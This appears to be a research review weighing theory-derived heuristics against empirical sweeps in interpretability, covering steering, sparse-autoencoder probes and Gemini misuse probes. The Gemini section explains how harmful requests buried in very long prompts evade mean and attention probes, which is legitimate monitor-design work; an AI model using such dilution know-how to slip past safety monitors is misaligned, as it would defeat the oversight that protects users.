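# Theory against search in interpretability: how often mechanistic ideas beat empirical sweeps

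## What counts as theory and what counts as search

Mechanistic interpretability is the field of AI research that tries to work out how trained neural networks do what they do. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights automatically, in small steps, to improve the network's performance on a large set of examples. Engineers design the training process, but they do not write the procedures that the trained network follows, and they almost never know what those procedures are. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making in practical terms, as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other goals, such as controlling the network more precisely or designing a better one.

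By that standard, understanding should help with ordinary engineering choices, such as which part of a model to alter, and by how much, to change its behaviour. An engineer using a theory-derived heuristic makes the choice with a rule that follows from a hypothesis or derivation about how the network works, and fixes that rule before comparing any options. In an empirical search, or sweep, the engineer tries many options, scores each on data and keeps the best, with no explanation of why it should win. How often the rule does as well as the sweep, and under what conditions, should influence what interpretability researchers work on and how seriously others take their claims to understand a model.

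### Inside a language model

Most of the evidence concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The transformer then turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that refine them. The vector at a given layer and token is called an activation. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, has 32 layers, and each of its activations is 4,096 numbers long. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and uses those probabilities to select the next token. It repeats this process for each token it writes.

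Each layer in a transformer adds its result to a running total, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They describe it as a communication channel in which one layer writes information, a later layer reads it, and the information stays unless some layer deletes it. Because the stream is a sum, an experimenter can add another vector to it.

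Each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron. The heads work independently, and they move information between tokens by reading from one token's residual stream and writing to another's. In language models of this kind, a head cannot read from later tokens. In "The bar is made of metal", an example from Jørgensen and Hansen's *Steering LLMs?* (2026), the activation at "bar" cannot distinguish a metal bar from one that serves drinks, because the words that settle it come later. The multilayer perceptron processes each token separately, using units called neurons. Many neurons and heads respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey and colleagues explain, so researchers have had to build more elaborate tools.

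### Tools for reading and changing activations

Some tools only read a network's internal state, and others intervene on it. According to Lincroft and colleagues, reading shows what a model represents, and intervening shows what it uses.

A probe, which is a small classifier trained on activations, belongs to the first kind. Researchers might record activations while a model reads true and false statements, then train the probe to tell the two apart. If it succeeds on new statements, the activations carry information about truth, but the model may not use that information.

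Steering changes a model's output by altering its activations while it runs. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) gave Llama 2 pairs of prompts, one ending in a flattering answer and the other in a non-flattering one, and averaged the differences in activations to get a vector. They then asked the model whether people should eat only dessert. When they added the vector at layer 13 with a strength, or multiplier, of 2, the model called this a great idea, and when they subtracted the same amount, it warned about sugar and fat.

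Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which the experimenter saves the activations from a run on "The Louvre is in", then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with one activation replaced by its saved counterpart. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the copied activation carried information about the landmark. Repeating this across the network is one way to do localization, which means identifying the components that store some information or produce a behaviour.

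A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out a task. Heimersheim and Nanda invent a tiny circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Real circuits are messier. Pruning is cruder, and is usually done to make a model smaller or faster. An engineer might delete the half of the weights closest to zero, then check how much performance the model lost.

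The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a response to the problem of neurons with many jobs. It is a second, smaller network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In the notation of Jørgensen and Hansen, with $x$ for the activation,

$$z = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

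Here $z$ lists how active each feature is, and has far more entries than $x$. The function $\sigma$ sets entries below a threshold to zero, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction of $x$. Training minimises $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_0$, the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the number of active features. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one concept, so that one feature might be active on text about baseball and on little else. Training doesn't guarantee this, and someone still has to find out afterwards what each feature responds to.

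### Three jobs for a theory

A mechanistic hypothesis is a claim about which internal parts of a network produce a behaviour, and how. An engineer choosing a setting can use such a hypothesis to pick it outright, to narrow the options before a search, or to explain the winning setting afterward.

*TopoSteer* (2026) chooses which layers to steer without any trial steering. It scores every layer from the geometry of the activations already needed to build the steering vector, then steers at the highest-scoring layers.

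Narrowing is more common. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, rank layers by how well the training examples separate along the steering direction. They place each example on that line, call the two groups of positions $P^+$ and $P^-$, and compute

$$d' = \frac{|\text{mean}(P^+) - \text{mean}(P^-)|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{var}(P^+) + \text{var}(P^-))}},$$

the gap between the groups relative to their spread. Their full sweep covers 22 layers at 5 strengths, or 110 steered runs for each behaviour. On multiple-choice questions, searching only the three layers with the highest $d'$ takes 15 runs and recovers a median of 97% of the best achievable improvement. Trusting the single top layer takes 5 runs and recovers 83%. So the same formula can narrow the choice of layer or make it, depending on how far the engineer relies on it. It is also touchy about details.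 When the authors moved to free-form answers and built the vectors from the last token of each response, the top layer recovered only 33%.

*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) explains its result after the fact. The authors used an exhaustive sweep to find the best layer for making models use analogies. They then noticed that the best layers were near the depth where the steering direction stops changing from layer to layer, and they suggest that by then the model has computed the concept but has not yet chosen words. This may well be right, but it saved them no trials, and they state plainly that the sweep determined their results. Someone else could use that depth to choose the layer in a new model, and in that study the choice would come from theory.

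A theory can save work only by picking an option or narrowing the options, and only picking competes directly with search. A theory that narrows the options helps the search, so its success should not count against search. The label a paper gives its method is a poor guide to whether the method is theory or search. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) describes a measure of curvature as a principled criterion for choosing layers, but its procedure is a short sweep that computes the measure at a few candidate layers and keeps whichever layer does best on a small validation set.

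Interpretability research has the same division. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, which usually sweeps over components one at a time to generate hypotheses, from confirmatory patching, which tests whether a proposed circuit accounts for the behaviour. Much of what later counts as theory therefore came from a search.

### What a rule saves, and what it cost

Suppose an engineer wants to steer a model with 32 layers. The steering vector can be an average difference, an SAE feature or the direction a probe has learned. The engineer also has 14 strengths to try, the number used in *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues' benchmark of steering methods. Trying every combination takes 32 × 3 × 14 = 1,344 trials, each of which means generating and scoring a batch of outputs. Following the rule "use the middle layer, with an average difference at the standard strength" takes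 one trial. If the rule is only "use the middle layer", it takes 42, because the engineer still has to try every method at every strength.

Comparing the rule with the full grid exaggerates its advantage, though, since few people search so wastefully. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tests every layer at two strengths, then tries eight nonzero strengths on a window of nine layers around the best one. For a 32-layer model, this method tests at most 136 settings where the grid would need 256, and it uses no theory of the network. Each trial in a sweep can also take little compute. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that the differences between layers are large compared with the noise, so a small test set is enough to find a good layer.

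The middle-layer rule came largely from sweeps. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of Llama 2 7B and found the strongest effects at layer 13 and its neighbours. Hundia and colleagues limit their "full" sweep to layers 10 to 31 because earlier studies, including that one, had found weak effects elsewhere. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) takes its only two candidate layers, 16 and 20, from prior work, then searches over strengths at each and keeps the best combination. *Where to Steer* (2026) chooses even its fixed baseline layer by sweeping all layers for each behaviour. Reusing a rule that came from earlier searches is sensible, but its success is little evidence that anyone understands the model.

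Such residue can also fail to carry over to other models. Raj's procedure chose layers 11 to 13 of 32 in Llama 2, but layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Alibaba's Qwen2.5, about two thirds of the way up. By contrast, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used the middle layer throughout, then checked it against three other depths in two small models and found that the middle layer steered best.

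Rules with a mechanistic rationale can also fail. One plausible rule is that steering should work best where a probe reads the concept best. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) tested this on two language models with the same architecture but different training objectives, and the rule failed in one of them. In that model, probe accuracy peaked at layer 8, but steering worked best at layers 5 to 7. The other model alone would have seemed to confirm the rule, because steering at layers 8 to 10 shifted its output by 90.8 percentage points, compared with 38.8 at layers 5 to 7.

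### Conditions for a fair contest

A comparison between a rule and a sweep is informative only if both get equal tuning effort. SAE features did badly on AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen tested them again more carefully, matching features to concepts using forum posts that people had tagged by topic and choosing a separate strength for each feature. The features then came close to LoRA, a light form of further training, and most of what had changed was the effort put into selection.

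They still fell short of prompting, which means asking the model in words to do the thing. Prompting is a strong baseline, and it is the simpler method that a new one has to beat. Beating a randomly chosen layer is weak evidence that a steering rule is useful, because no engineer would choose the layer at random.

The final score has to come from held-out data, meaning data used neither for training nor for selecting among the options, because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. Panickssery and colleagues chose their layer by its effect on the test questions, so those questions were no longer held out in this strict sense. Raj's design is cleaner because it freezes each setting before the final evaluation and never makes a new choice after a failure. Across 109 frozen interventions, the average effect on behaviour was almost the same on the selection data (0.125) as on the test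 data (0.124). But under the strictest limit on lost capability, a side effect of the interventions, only 9 of 24 settings passed both tests. Held-out questions of the same type also leave distribution shift untested, meaning a difference between the data a method was built on and the data it is used on. When Raj built flattery vectors from one subject area and tried them in another, the median case kept 46.5% of its effect, counting only vectors that had clearly worked in the original area.

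Researchers comparing theory with search should agree on the metric beforehand. Zhang and Nanda found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) that changing the metric, or the way of corrupting the prompt, can change which components patching identifies. In steering experiments, Hundia and colleagues warn that very strong steering often produces gibberish, which a judge may score as successful hallucination, so they discarded any setting at which too many answers stopped being fluent. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), a study of models that recover from steering partway through an answer, ran one model at two layers and kept the layer where recovery was more frequent. The authors acknowledge that choosing layers this way could introduce bias.

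Few published comparisons meet all of these conditions. The nine cases below are also not a random sample of the occasions when an engineer could have used either a rule or a sweep, and researchers tend to write up the comparisons that had interesting results. The cases can show when each approach wins, but counting them does not give an unbiased estimate of how often each one does.

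## Sparse autoencoder features as probes

A language model's activations have a few thousand dimensions, but the model can evidently distinguish far more than a few thousand concepts. The superposition hypothesis is an explanation of how it does this. It holds that the network represents each concept as a direction in activation space and uses many more directions than it has dimensions, which works because only a few concepts are present at once. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write an activation $x$ of $n$ numbers as

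$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j, \qquad m \gg n,$$

where $f_j$ is the direction for concept $j$ and $a_j$ is its strength, which is never negative and is usually zero.

Suppose an activation of two numbers represents three concepts, with directions 120 degrees apart. If only concept 1 is present, at strength 1, a linear reading along its direction gives 1. If concept 2 is also present at strength 1, the reading drops to 1/2, because its direction points partly away from the first. Concept 1 alone at half strength gives the same reading, so this reading can't distinguish the two cases. But if at most two concepts are ever present at once, each point in the plane matches exactly one set of strengths, and a method that uses this fact can recover them.

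An SAE attempts this recovery without being given the concepts in advance. If it succeeds, its features are the concepts the network uses, and they should make better inputs to a probe than raw activations. An ordinary probe has thousands of weights, so with few labelled examples many settings fit equally well, and most of them are wrong. A probe on 16 well-chosen features has 16 weights, so it is less able to fit mistaken labels and should need only a few examples of a rare class to find the relevant feature. It should also work better under distribution shift, because it would rely on the concept rather than on correlations specific to the training data.

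SAE features miss some information because an SAE's reconstruction is imperfect. The theory therefore predicts that SAE probes will lose when clean labels are plentiful and win when labels are scarce, noisy or unbalanced, or when the data shift.

### The toolbox test

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this prediction on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. These ranged from easy ones, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, to hard ones, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. The main experiments used layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B and SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million features. To build an SAE probe, the researchers picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. Logistic regression is a simple classifier that turns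 a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability.

The baselines were five standard methods on raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression after compression to fewer dimensions, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The metric for all probes was AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gets 1.

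SAEs come in many sizes, and if the authors had picked the best one on the test data, those data would no longer have been held out. They instead imitated an engineer who cannot see the test data. For each task, this engineer tunes all five baselines, keeps the one with the highest AUC on validation data, and only then measures its test AUC. The engineer then repeats the procedure with SAE probes added to the toolbox. If $P$ is the set of baselines and $P'$ is the same set plus the SAE probes, the value of having SAEs is

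$$\Delta = \text{AUC}^{\text{test}}_{P'} - \text{AUC}^{\text{test}}_{P}.$$

When a baseline has the best validation score, $\Delta$ is zero. When the procedure picks an SAE probe instead, $\Delta$ is positive if that probe really is better and negative if it only looked better on the validation data. The paper calls this procedure the "quiver of arrows". In this report's terms, the SAE probe is a candidate from theory, and choosing by validation score is search.

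With plentiful, balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. That was consistent with the theory. But SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in the harder conditions either. These experiments varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. The procedure often chose SAE probes in these conditions, for up to 40 datasets, partly because it broke ties in their favour, but the chosen probes were no better on average.

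Wrong labels also spoil the validation data, so the label-noise experiment used a different design. It compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression after flipping up to half of the training labels. The SAE probe did better on some datasets but not on average. The results for scarce, unbalanced and noisy labels held up on Llama-3.1-8B, and simple baselines also did better in AxBench's concept-detection test.

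The toolbox test has its own biases. The paper acknowledges that adding several SAE probes creates more chances to pick a bad one, though SAE probes also lost in direct comparisons. The test also used layer 20 because the baselines did best there. A commenter on *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a post about the paper, objected that a concept might be spread over many features at layer 20 but have its own feature at another layer. A dense probe, unlike a probe on a few features, can handle that by combining many weak signals. The respondent accepted the point in principle but expected it to make little difference.

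Weak baselines explain some of the earlier optimism. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, 2024) presented preliminary experiments from Anthropic that, according to Kantamneni and colleagues, gave SAE probes a slight edge on a single dataset. The method took each feature's maximum over all the tokens in a prompt. The baseline did the same with each raw dimension, which makes little sense because single dimensions rarely mean anything. When Kantamneni and colleagues pooled SAE features this way, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they improved the baseline by combining tokens with a learned weighting, like the one in an attention head. They had wanted SAEs to win, but they write in the post that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline.

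### When the data shift

Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes under distribution shift on eight tasks, for example by translating the prompts or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", a single SAE feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English prompts but only 0.64 on French ones, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The feature isn't necessarily flawed, since an English phrase is a valid concept, though a narrower one than the task required.

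One test of whether the probes relied on irrelevant features was to drop those that a language model ranked least relevant. This raised AUC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks, far less than the probes had lost in the shift.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a more detailed test on a practical problem, detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, some containing jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to comply with harmful requests). The shifted test set came from other datasets and used unseen jailbreaks. It also included prompts that looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to list synonyms for words in a dangerous question. The team expected SAE probes to have an advantage on this set.

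An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the original distribution and 0.999 on the shifted one. Probes on a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 features fitted it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but were clearly worse on the shifted set. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap. SAE probes could hardly have beaten a baseline of 0.999, but they fell short of matching it, even though the theory had favoured them under distribution shift.

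Smith and colleagues offer several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. Or spurious patterns may have features of their own, so limiting a probe to a few features would not necessarily lead it to the right ones. To test whether SAEs lose important information, the team compared linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation with probes trained on the activation itself. The results support that idea, since using the reconstruction lowered AUC by only 0.002 on ordinary test data but by 0.048 on the shifted data. The team concluded that SAEs were unlikely to be a "magic bullet" and moved most of its effort elsewhere, while keeping them as a tool. It also became less sure that the original prediction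 followed from the theory.

### A production system where SAE probes won

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) reports the opposite result. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to its AI agents. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained several kinds of probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, using synthetic messages for privacy reasons. SAE probes lost much less performance than the others in the move from synthetic to real messages. They also beat attention-based probes that Goodfire had tuned extensively, and Rakuten put the SAE probes into use.

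Goodfire was surprised by this and suggested some possible reasons. The shift may have been larger than in earlier studies. The probes labelled individual tokens, whereas the earlier work classified whole prompts. The SAE was also smaller relative to the model, with 8 features per dimension instead of the usual 32, which may have fragmented each concept less. Goodfire had also trained the SAE on both English and Japanese text, which could matter given that the "living room" feature failed in French. On English data alone, SAE probes did not beat ordinary ones even before the shift.

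The report covers one task and comes from a company with an interest in the outcome. A small language model that Goodfire fine-tuned equalled the SAE probes on one measure of recall and beat them on another. Still, the result comes from a real deployment with a distribution shift. Goodfire found the best probe by comparing a range of methods, and a team that had ruled out SAE probes because of the 2025 averages would have missed it.

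### Whether SAEs learn the right features

The prediction was based on the assumption that SAE features are the concepts a network uses. Korznikov and colleagues tested this assumption on artificial activations built from known directions. Each activation had 100 numbers and combined about 20 of 3,200 directions, some of which were much more common than others. Four kinds of SAE each explained about 71% of the variation in the data, which would normally count as a decent reconstruction. Three of them found only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones, while the fourth found 43%.

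Nobody knows the true directions in a real model like Gemma-2-2B, so for that model Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions that had some parts fixed at random values or kept close to random. They report that single-feature probes reached 0.69 accuracy with the random baselines and 0.72 with the trained SAEs. At one setting, an SAE with completely random output directions scored 0.70, the same as the trained one. These SAEs had 73,728 features each. With that many to choose from, some will match a concept by chance, so a good single-feature probe is weak evidence that the SAE has found the network's own concepts. Each baseline still had some trained parts, so it wasn't pure noise. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs.

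If the features are wrong, the theory of superposition could be right and the SAEs at fault. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, defend this view. An SAE computes all its feature strengths in one quick pass. Classical sparse coding instead solves a separate problem for each activation,

$$\min_{h}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - Wh\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert h\rVert_1,$$

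where the columns of $W$ are the dictionary of directions and $h$ lists their strengths. The authors tested both on artificial data with a particular kind of shift, in which familiar concepts appear in new combinations. With the true dictionary, sparse coding reached about 97% accuracy on the new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts, so superposition does not make the task impossible. With the SAE's dictionary it did little better than the SAE, because many of the directions were wrong.

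Sparse coding with a learned dictionary beat a linear probe by 92% to 83% on problems with up to 500 concepts, but fell behind on larger ones. A language model presumably has far more than 500 concepts. On eight text-classification datasets with Gemma-2-2B, the method averaged 95.8%, against 95.6% for a linear probe and 94.6% for an SAE. The gain over the linear probe is very small, and none of the datasets involved a distribution shift.

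Barin-Pacela and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect linear probes to struggle. With a million concepts and 100 active at once, a nonlinear method can recover the concepts from activations of about 920 numbers, while a linear one needs about 20,000. Activations in typical models have around 4,000. Yet DeepMind's linear probe was nearly perfect. Linear probes may do so much better in practice than the calculation suggests because a probe needs to recover only one concept, while the calculation is about recovering all of them.

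After these 2026 results, the 2025 conclusion still holds that someone with a concept in mind and some labelled examples should start with logistic regression on raw activations. But the results do change the diagnosis, because they show that the prediction has failed only for existing SAEs. None of these studies tested it on a language model with a dictionary known to be good.

### Finding concepts without labels

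A supervised probe needs someone to name the concept first. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs have failed mainly on tasks where the concept is already known, and have succeeded at finding concepts the researcher doesn't know in advance. In one study they describe, Movva and colleagues investigated what makes people click on news headlines. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the features that predicted clicks, and had a language model describe each one. This produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or asking a language model for ideas. A similar method, applied to human ratings of chatbot answers, showed that raters often preferred toxic responses.

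An SAE's errors do less damage when its features are used to suggest concepts, because the researcher can then label the data for a concept directly and check whether the pattern holds without using the SAE again. Peng and colleagues point out that a probe has no such second stage, so an unreliable feature makes the probe unreliable.

SAE features can help find spurious patterns in training data. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that the best feature for separating human text from ChatGPT's responded mostly to punctuation. The AI texts in their dataset were more likely to end with a full stop. Another feature, which responded to ungrammatical sentences, led them to suspect errors in CoLA, a widely used dataset of grammar judgements. They asked three language models to judge 1,000 of its sentences, and the majority disagreed with the official label on 25%. Logistic regression also revealed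 both problems when they looked at the examples on which it responded most strongly. They still found SAEs considerably easier to use for this, and they doubt that logistic regression would catch a spurious pattern that was only the second or third most important in the data.

The CoLA case also slightly supports the original theory. On the sentences with wrong labels, the single grammar feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression trained on the same faulty data, as expected if a probe with only one input has little capacity to learn mistakes. But this is only one dataset, and it was examined because the feature looked interesting.

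Similarly, DeepMind's team used an SAE feature for question marks to discover that all the questions in an early version of their data were in the harmless half. They removed this and other formatting differences before running the comparison. The linear probe that beat the SAE probes was therefore trained on data cleaned with the help of SAEs.

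## Designing misuse probes for Gemini by hand and by automated search

In the DeepMind test where SAE probes lost, an ordinary linear probe detected harmful requests almost perfectly. Linear probes did much worse when the company built probes to monitor Gemini, its main language model. One that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of the harmful requests in very long prompts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) worked out why existing probes failed and designed new ones by hand. They also ran an automated search over about 2,500 designs. They evaluated the results of both approaches on the same tests, which allows an unusually direct comparison of theory with search.

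The probes had to decide whether a prompt asked for help with a cyberattack. A second language model can make that judgement, but running one on every prompt is expensive. A probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much because it reuses activations that Gemini already computes. All the probes read a single layer, halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, but the researchers trained the probes only on shorter ones because long prompts are expensive to process. The long harmless prompts in the test set averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code. The long harmful prompts combined similar material with a short harmful request.

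### How a short signal gets lost in a long prompt

The probe has to turn the activations at all of a prompt's tokens into one score. With $x_j$ for the activation at token $j$ of $n$, the mean probe learns a single direction $w$ and averages:

$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j.$$

An attention probe lets some tokens count for more. It first passes each activation through a small network to get $y_j$. Each of its $H$ heads then has a learned vector $v_h$ that scores the token and another, $q_h$, that sets the token's weight:

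$$f_{\text{attn}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\sum_{j} e^{q_h^\top y_j}\,(v_h^\top y_j)}{\sum_{j} e^{q_h^\top y_j}}.$$

Suppose ten harmful tokens score 8 each, all other tokens score −1, and a mean probe flags any prompt whose mean score is above zero. In a prompt of 50 tokens the mean is (80 − 40)/50 = 0.8, so the probe catches the request. In a prompt of a million tokens the mean is about −1, and the probe misses it.

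Attention delays this problem but doesn't remove it. If each harmful token gets $e^5 \approx 148$ times the weight of an ordinary one, the score at 50 tokens is 7.8. But the small weights of the ordinary tokens add up, cancelling the signal at about 12,000 tokens and bringing the score to −0.99 at a million. An attention probe can represent a weight ratio above 12,500, which would fix this. But a ratio of 148 already gives the right answer on short prompts, so training on them does little to increase it.

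Kramár and colleagues' first remedy, MultiMax, drops the averaging and keeps each head's highest-scoring token:

$$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_{j}\; v_h^\top y_j.$$

With one head, the example now scores 8 at any length. The drawback is that a million harmless tokens give a million chances for one of them to score high by accident. The second remedy averages within short windows and takes the maximum over windows. It combines attention with an earlier design from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025). For one head and a window of ten tokens,

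$$f_{\text{rolling}} = \max_{t}\; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q^\top y_j}\,(v^\top y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q^\top y_j}}.$$

Ten harmful tokens in a row that each score 8 still give the window a score of 8. A single harmless token that scores 8 among neighbours at −1 triggers MultiMax, but with equal weights the window gives (8 − 9)/10 = −0.1. The window protects less against this kind of false positive if the attention weights favour that token.

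### The hand designs

Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random seeds, which set the probe's starting weights, and kept the seed with the lowest validation error. Their overall test error is a weighted average, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions.

| Probe | Overall test error | Harmful long prompts missed | False alarms on harmless long prompts |
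|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 6.18% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 3.53% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 5.35% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 38.14% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Rolling-window attention (selected) | 2.64% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Evolved, early in the search | 2.87% | 7.8% | 1.1% |
| Evolved, end of the search | 2.53% | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 2.38% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

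The misses are what the dilution argument predicts. Without long training prompts, both averaging probes missed most of the harmful long prompts, while every probe that took a maximum missed fewer than 8%. (The paper at one point describes the attention probe's problem on long prompts as false alarms, but in the results it raised none there.)

The argument was much less useful for predicting false alarms. The seemingly minor change from ten heads to twenty made MultiMax useless. Another variant, trained with attention and switched to MultiMax only for testing, had an error of 21.93%. Errors across the seven hand-designed variants ranged from 2.50% to 38.14%. The theory gave the researchers a promising family of designs, but they still had to test them to find a good one. They had seen the test results when they chose their preferred probe, although they passed over the variant with the lowest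 error because its error bars were wider.

The theory in this case is also about the probe, not about Gemini. Anyone could derive dilution from the formula for a weighted average without knowing how Gemini represents a cyberattack. So the success of the hand design is good evidence that it helps to think before running a sweep, but weak evidence that it helps to understand a language model's internals.

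Dilution isn't an absolute limit either. When the researchers included long prompts in the training data, an ordinary attention probe reached 2.38%, slightly better than any of the new designs. But the activations no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory, and training cost 22 times as much. The better design avoided most of that cost, which matters a great deal to anyone planning to train thousands of candidates.

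### The automated search

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs and an automatic test scores them. The best programs become examples for the next round, a process that *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares to natural selection. Kramár and colleagues started AlphaEvolve from a plain attention probe and used it to generate and score about 2,500 designs in one large run. They then took one design from early in the run and one from the end, retrained both on the final training data, and tested them alongside the hand-designed probes.

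The early design was MultiMax with a learned weight for each head. The final one also takes a maximum over tokens, along with a minimum, and adds gates and two penalties on the weights. So the search arrived at the same basic remedy as the researchers. This supports their diagnosis, but it isn't fully independent evidence. As they point out, taking a maximum over local windows is well established in text classification, and the language model writing the programs had probably learned about it in training. The search therefore probably drew on earlier ideas, even though it had no explicit theory.

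The final evolved probe scored 2.53% and the selected hand design 2.64%. To test whether this difference was meaningful, the researchers used a bootstrap. They repeatedly resampled the 100 seeds for each design, kept the seed with the lowest validation error as before, and compared the test errors of the two chosen seeds. The hand design won 51% of the time, so neither was reliably better. Against the plain attention probe, the hand design won more than 99.6% of the time and the evolved probe more than 96%. The bootstrap accounts only for variation between seeds, so a different set of test prompts could shift these results.

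The ranking also depends on the weight given to missed attacks. The researchers first set it to 1, then raised it to 5 because the resulting probes missed too many attacks. Under the original weights, the hand design scored 0.88%, plain attention 0.94% and the evolved probe 0.96%, so neither approach improved much on plain attention. The researchers had run AlphaEvolve early in the project, with a third weighting and without the multi-turn conversations they later added to the training data. They suspect that a new run with the final data would do better.

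The search, on the other hand, had some help, because its score included errors on long prompts, a type of data that the main comparison otherwise reserved for testing. The paper argues that this probably didn't distort the result, since the evolved design also did well on a different model and public datasets. But those datasets involve no shift from short to long prompts, so they can't show whether it did. Plain attention did as well on them as the evolved probe and slightly better than the rolling-window design. The human designers had also seen how attention probes behaved on long prompts before proposing MultiMax.

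Running the search took a lot of human work. Kramár and colleagues recommend starting with a small run, checking measures that the system isn't optimising, finding out why they lag behind, and only then running a larger search. The evolved programs contained comments that loosely explained them. Late in the run, these comments began to mention ideas such as "Holographic Attention", probably because one of the prompts had asked the model for crazy ideas.

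### Selection inflation

How far luck inflates the best score in a search depends on the number of candidates and on the noise. Suppose that all $K$ candidates are equally good and that each score has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The winner then looks better than it is by an average of

$$\sigma\,\kappa_K, \qquad \kappa_K = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z_1,\dots,Z_K)\big],$$

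where the $Z$s are standard normal variables. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give $\kappa_4 \approx 1.03$ and $\kappa_{16} \approx 1.77$. For 2,500 candidates, $\kappa$ is about 3.5.

If every candidate has a true error of 3.5% and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, the best of 2,500 will show an error about 3.5 standard deviations below the true value, or 3.5 − (3.5 × 0.3) = 2.45%. This looks like a 30% improvement but is entirely noise. The best of only four candidates would show about 3.2%. The apparent gain grows slowly with the number of candidates and shrinks with the square root of the amount of evaluation data, so four times the data halves it.

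Real candidates differ in quality, so search is still worthwhile. If their true quality varies with standard deviation $s$, we can expect a fraction $s^2/(s^2+\sigma^2)$ of the winner's apparent lead over the average candidate to be real. When the real differences are as large as the noise, that fraction is one half.

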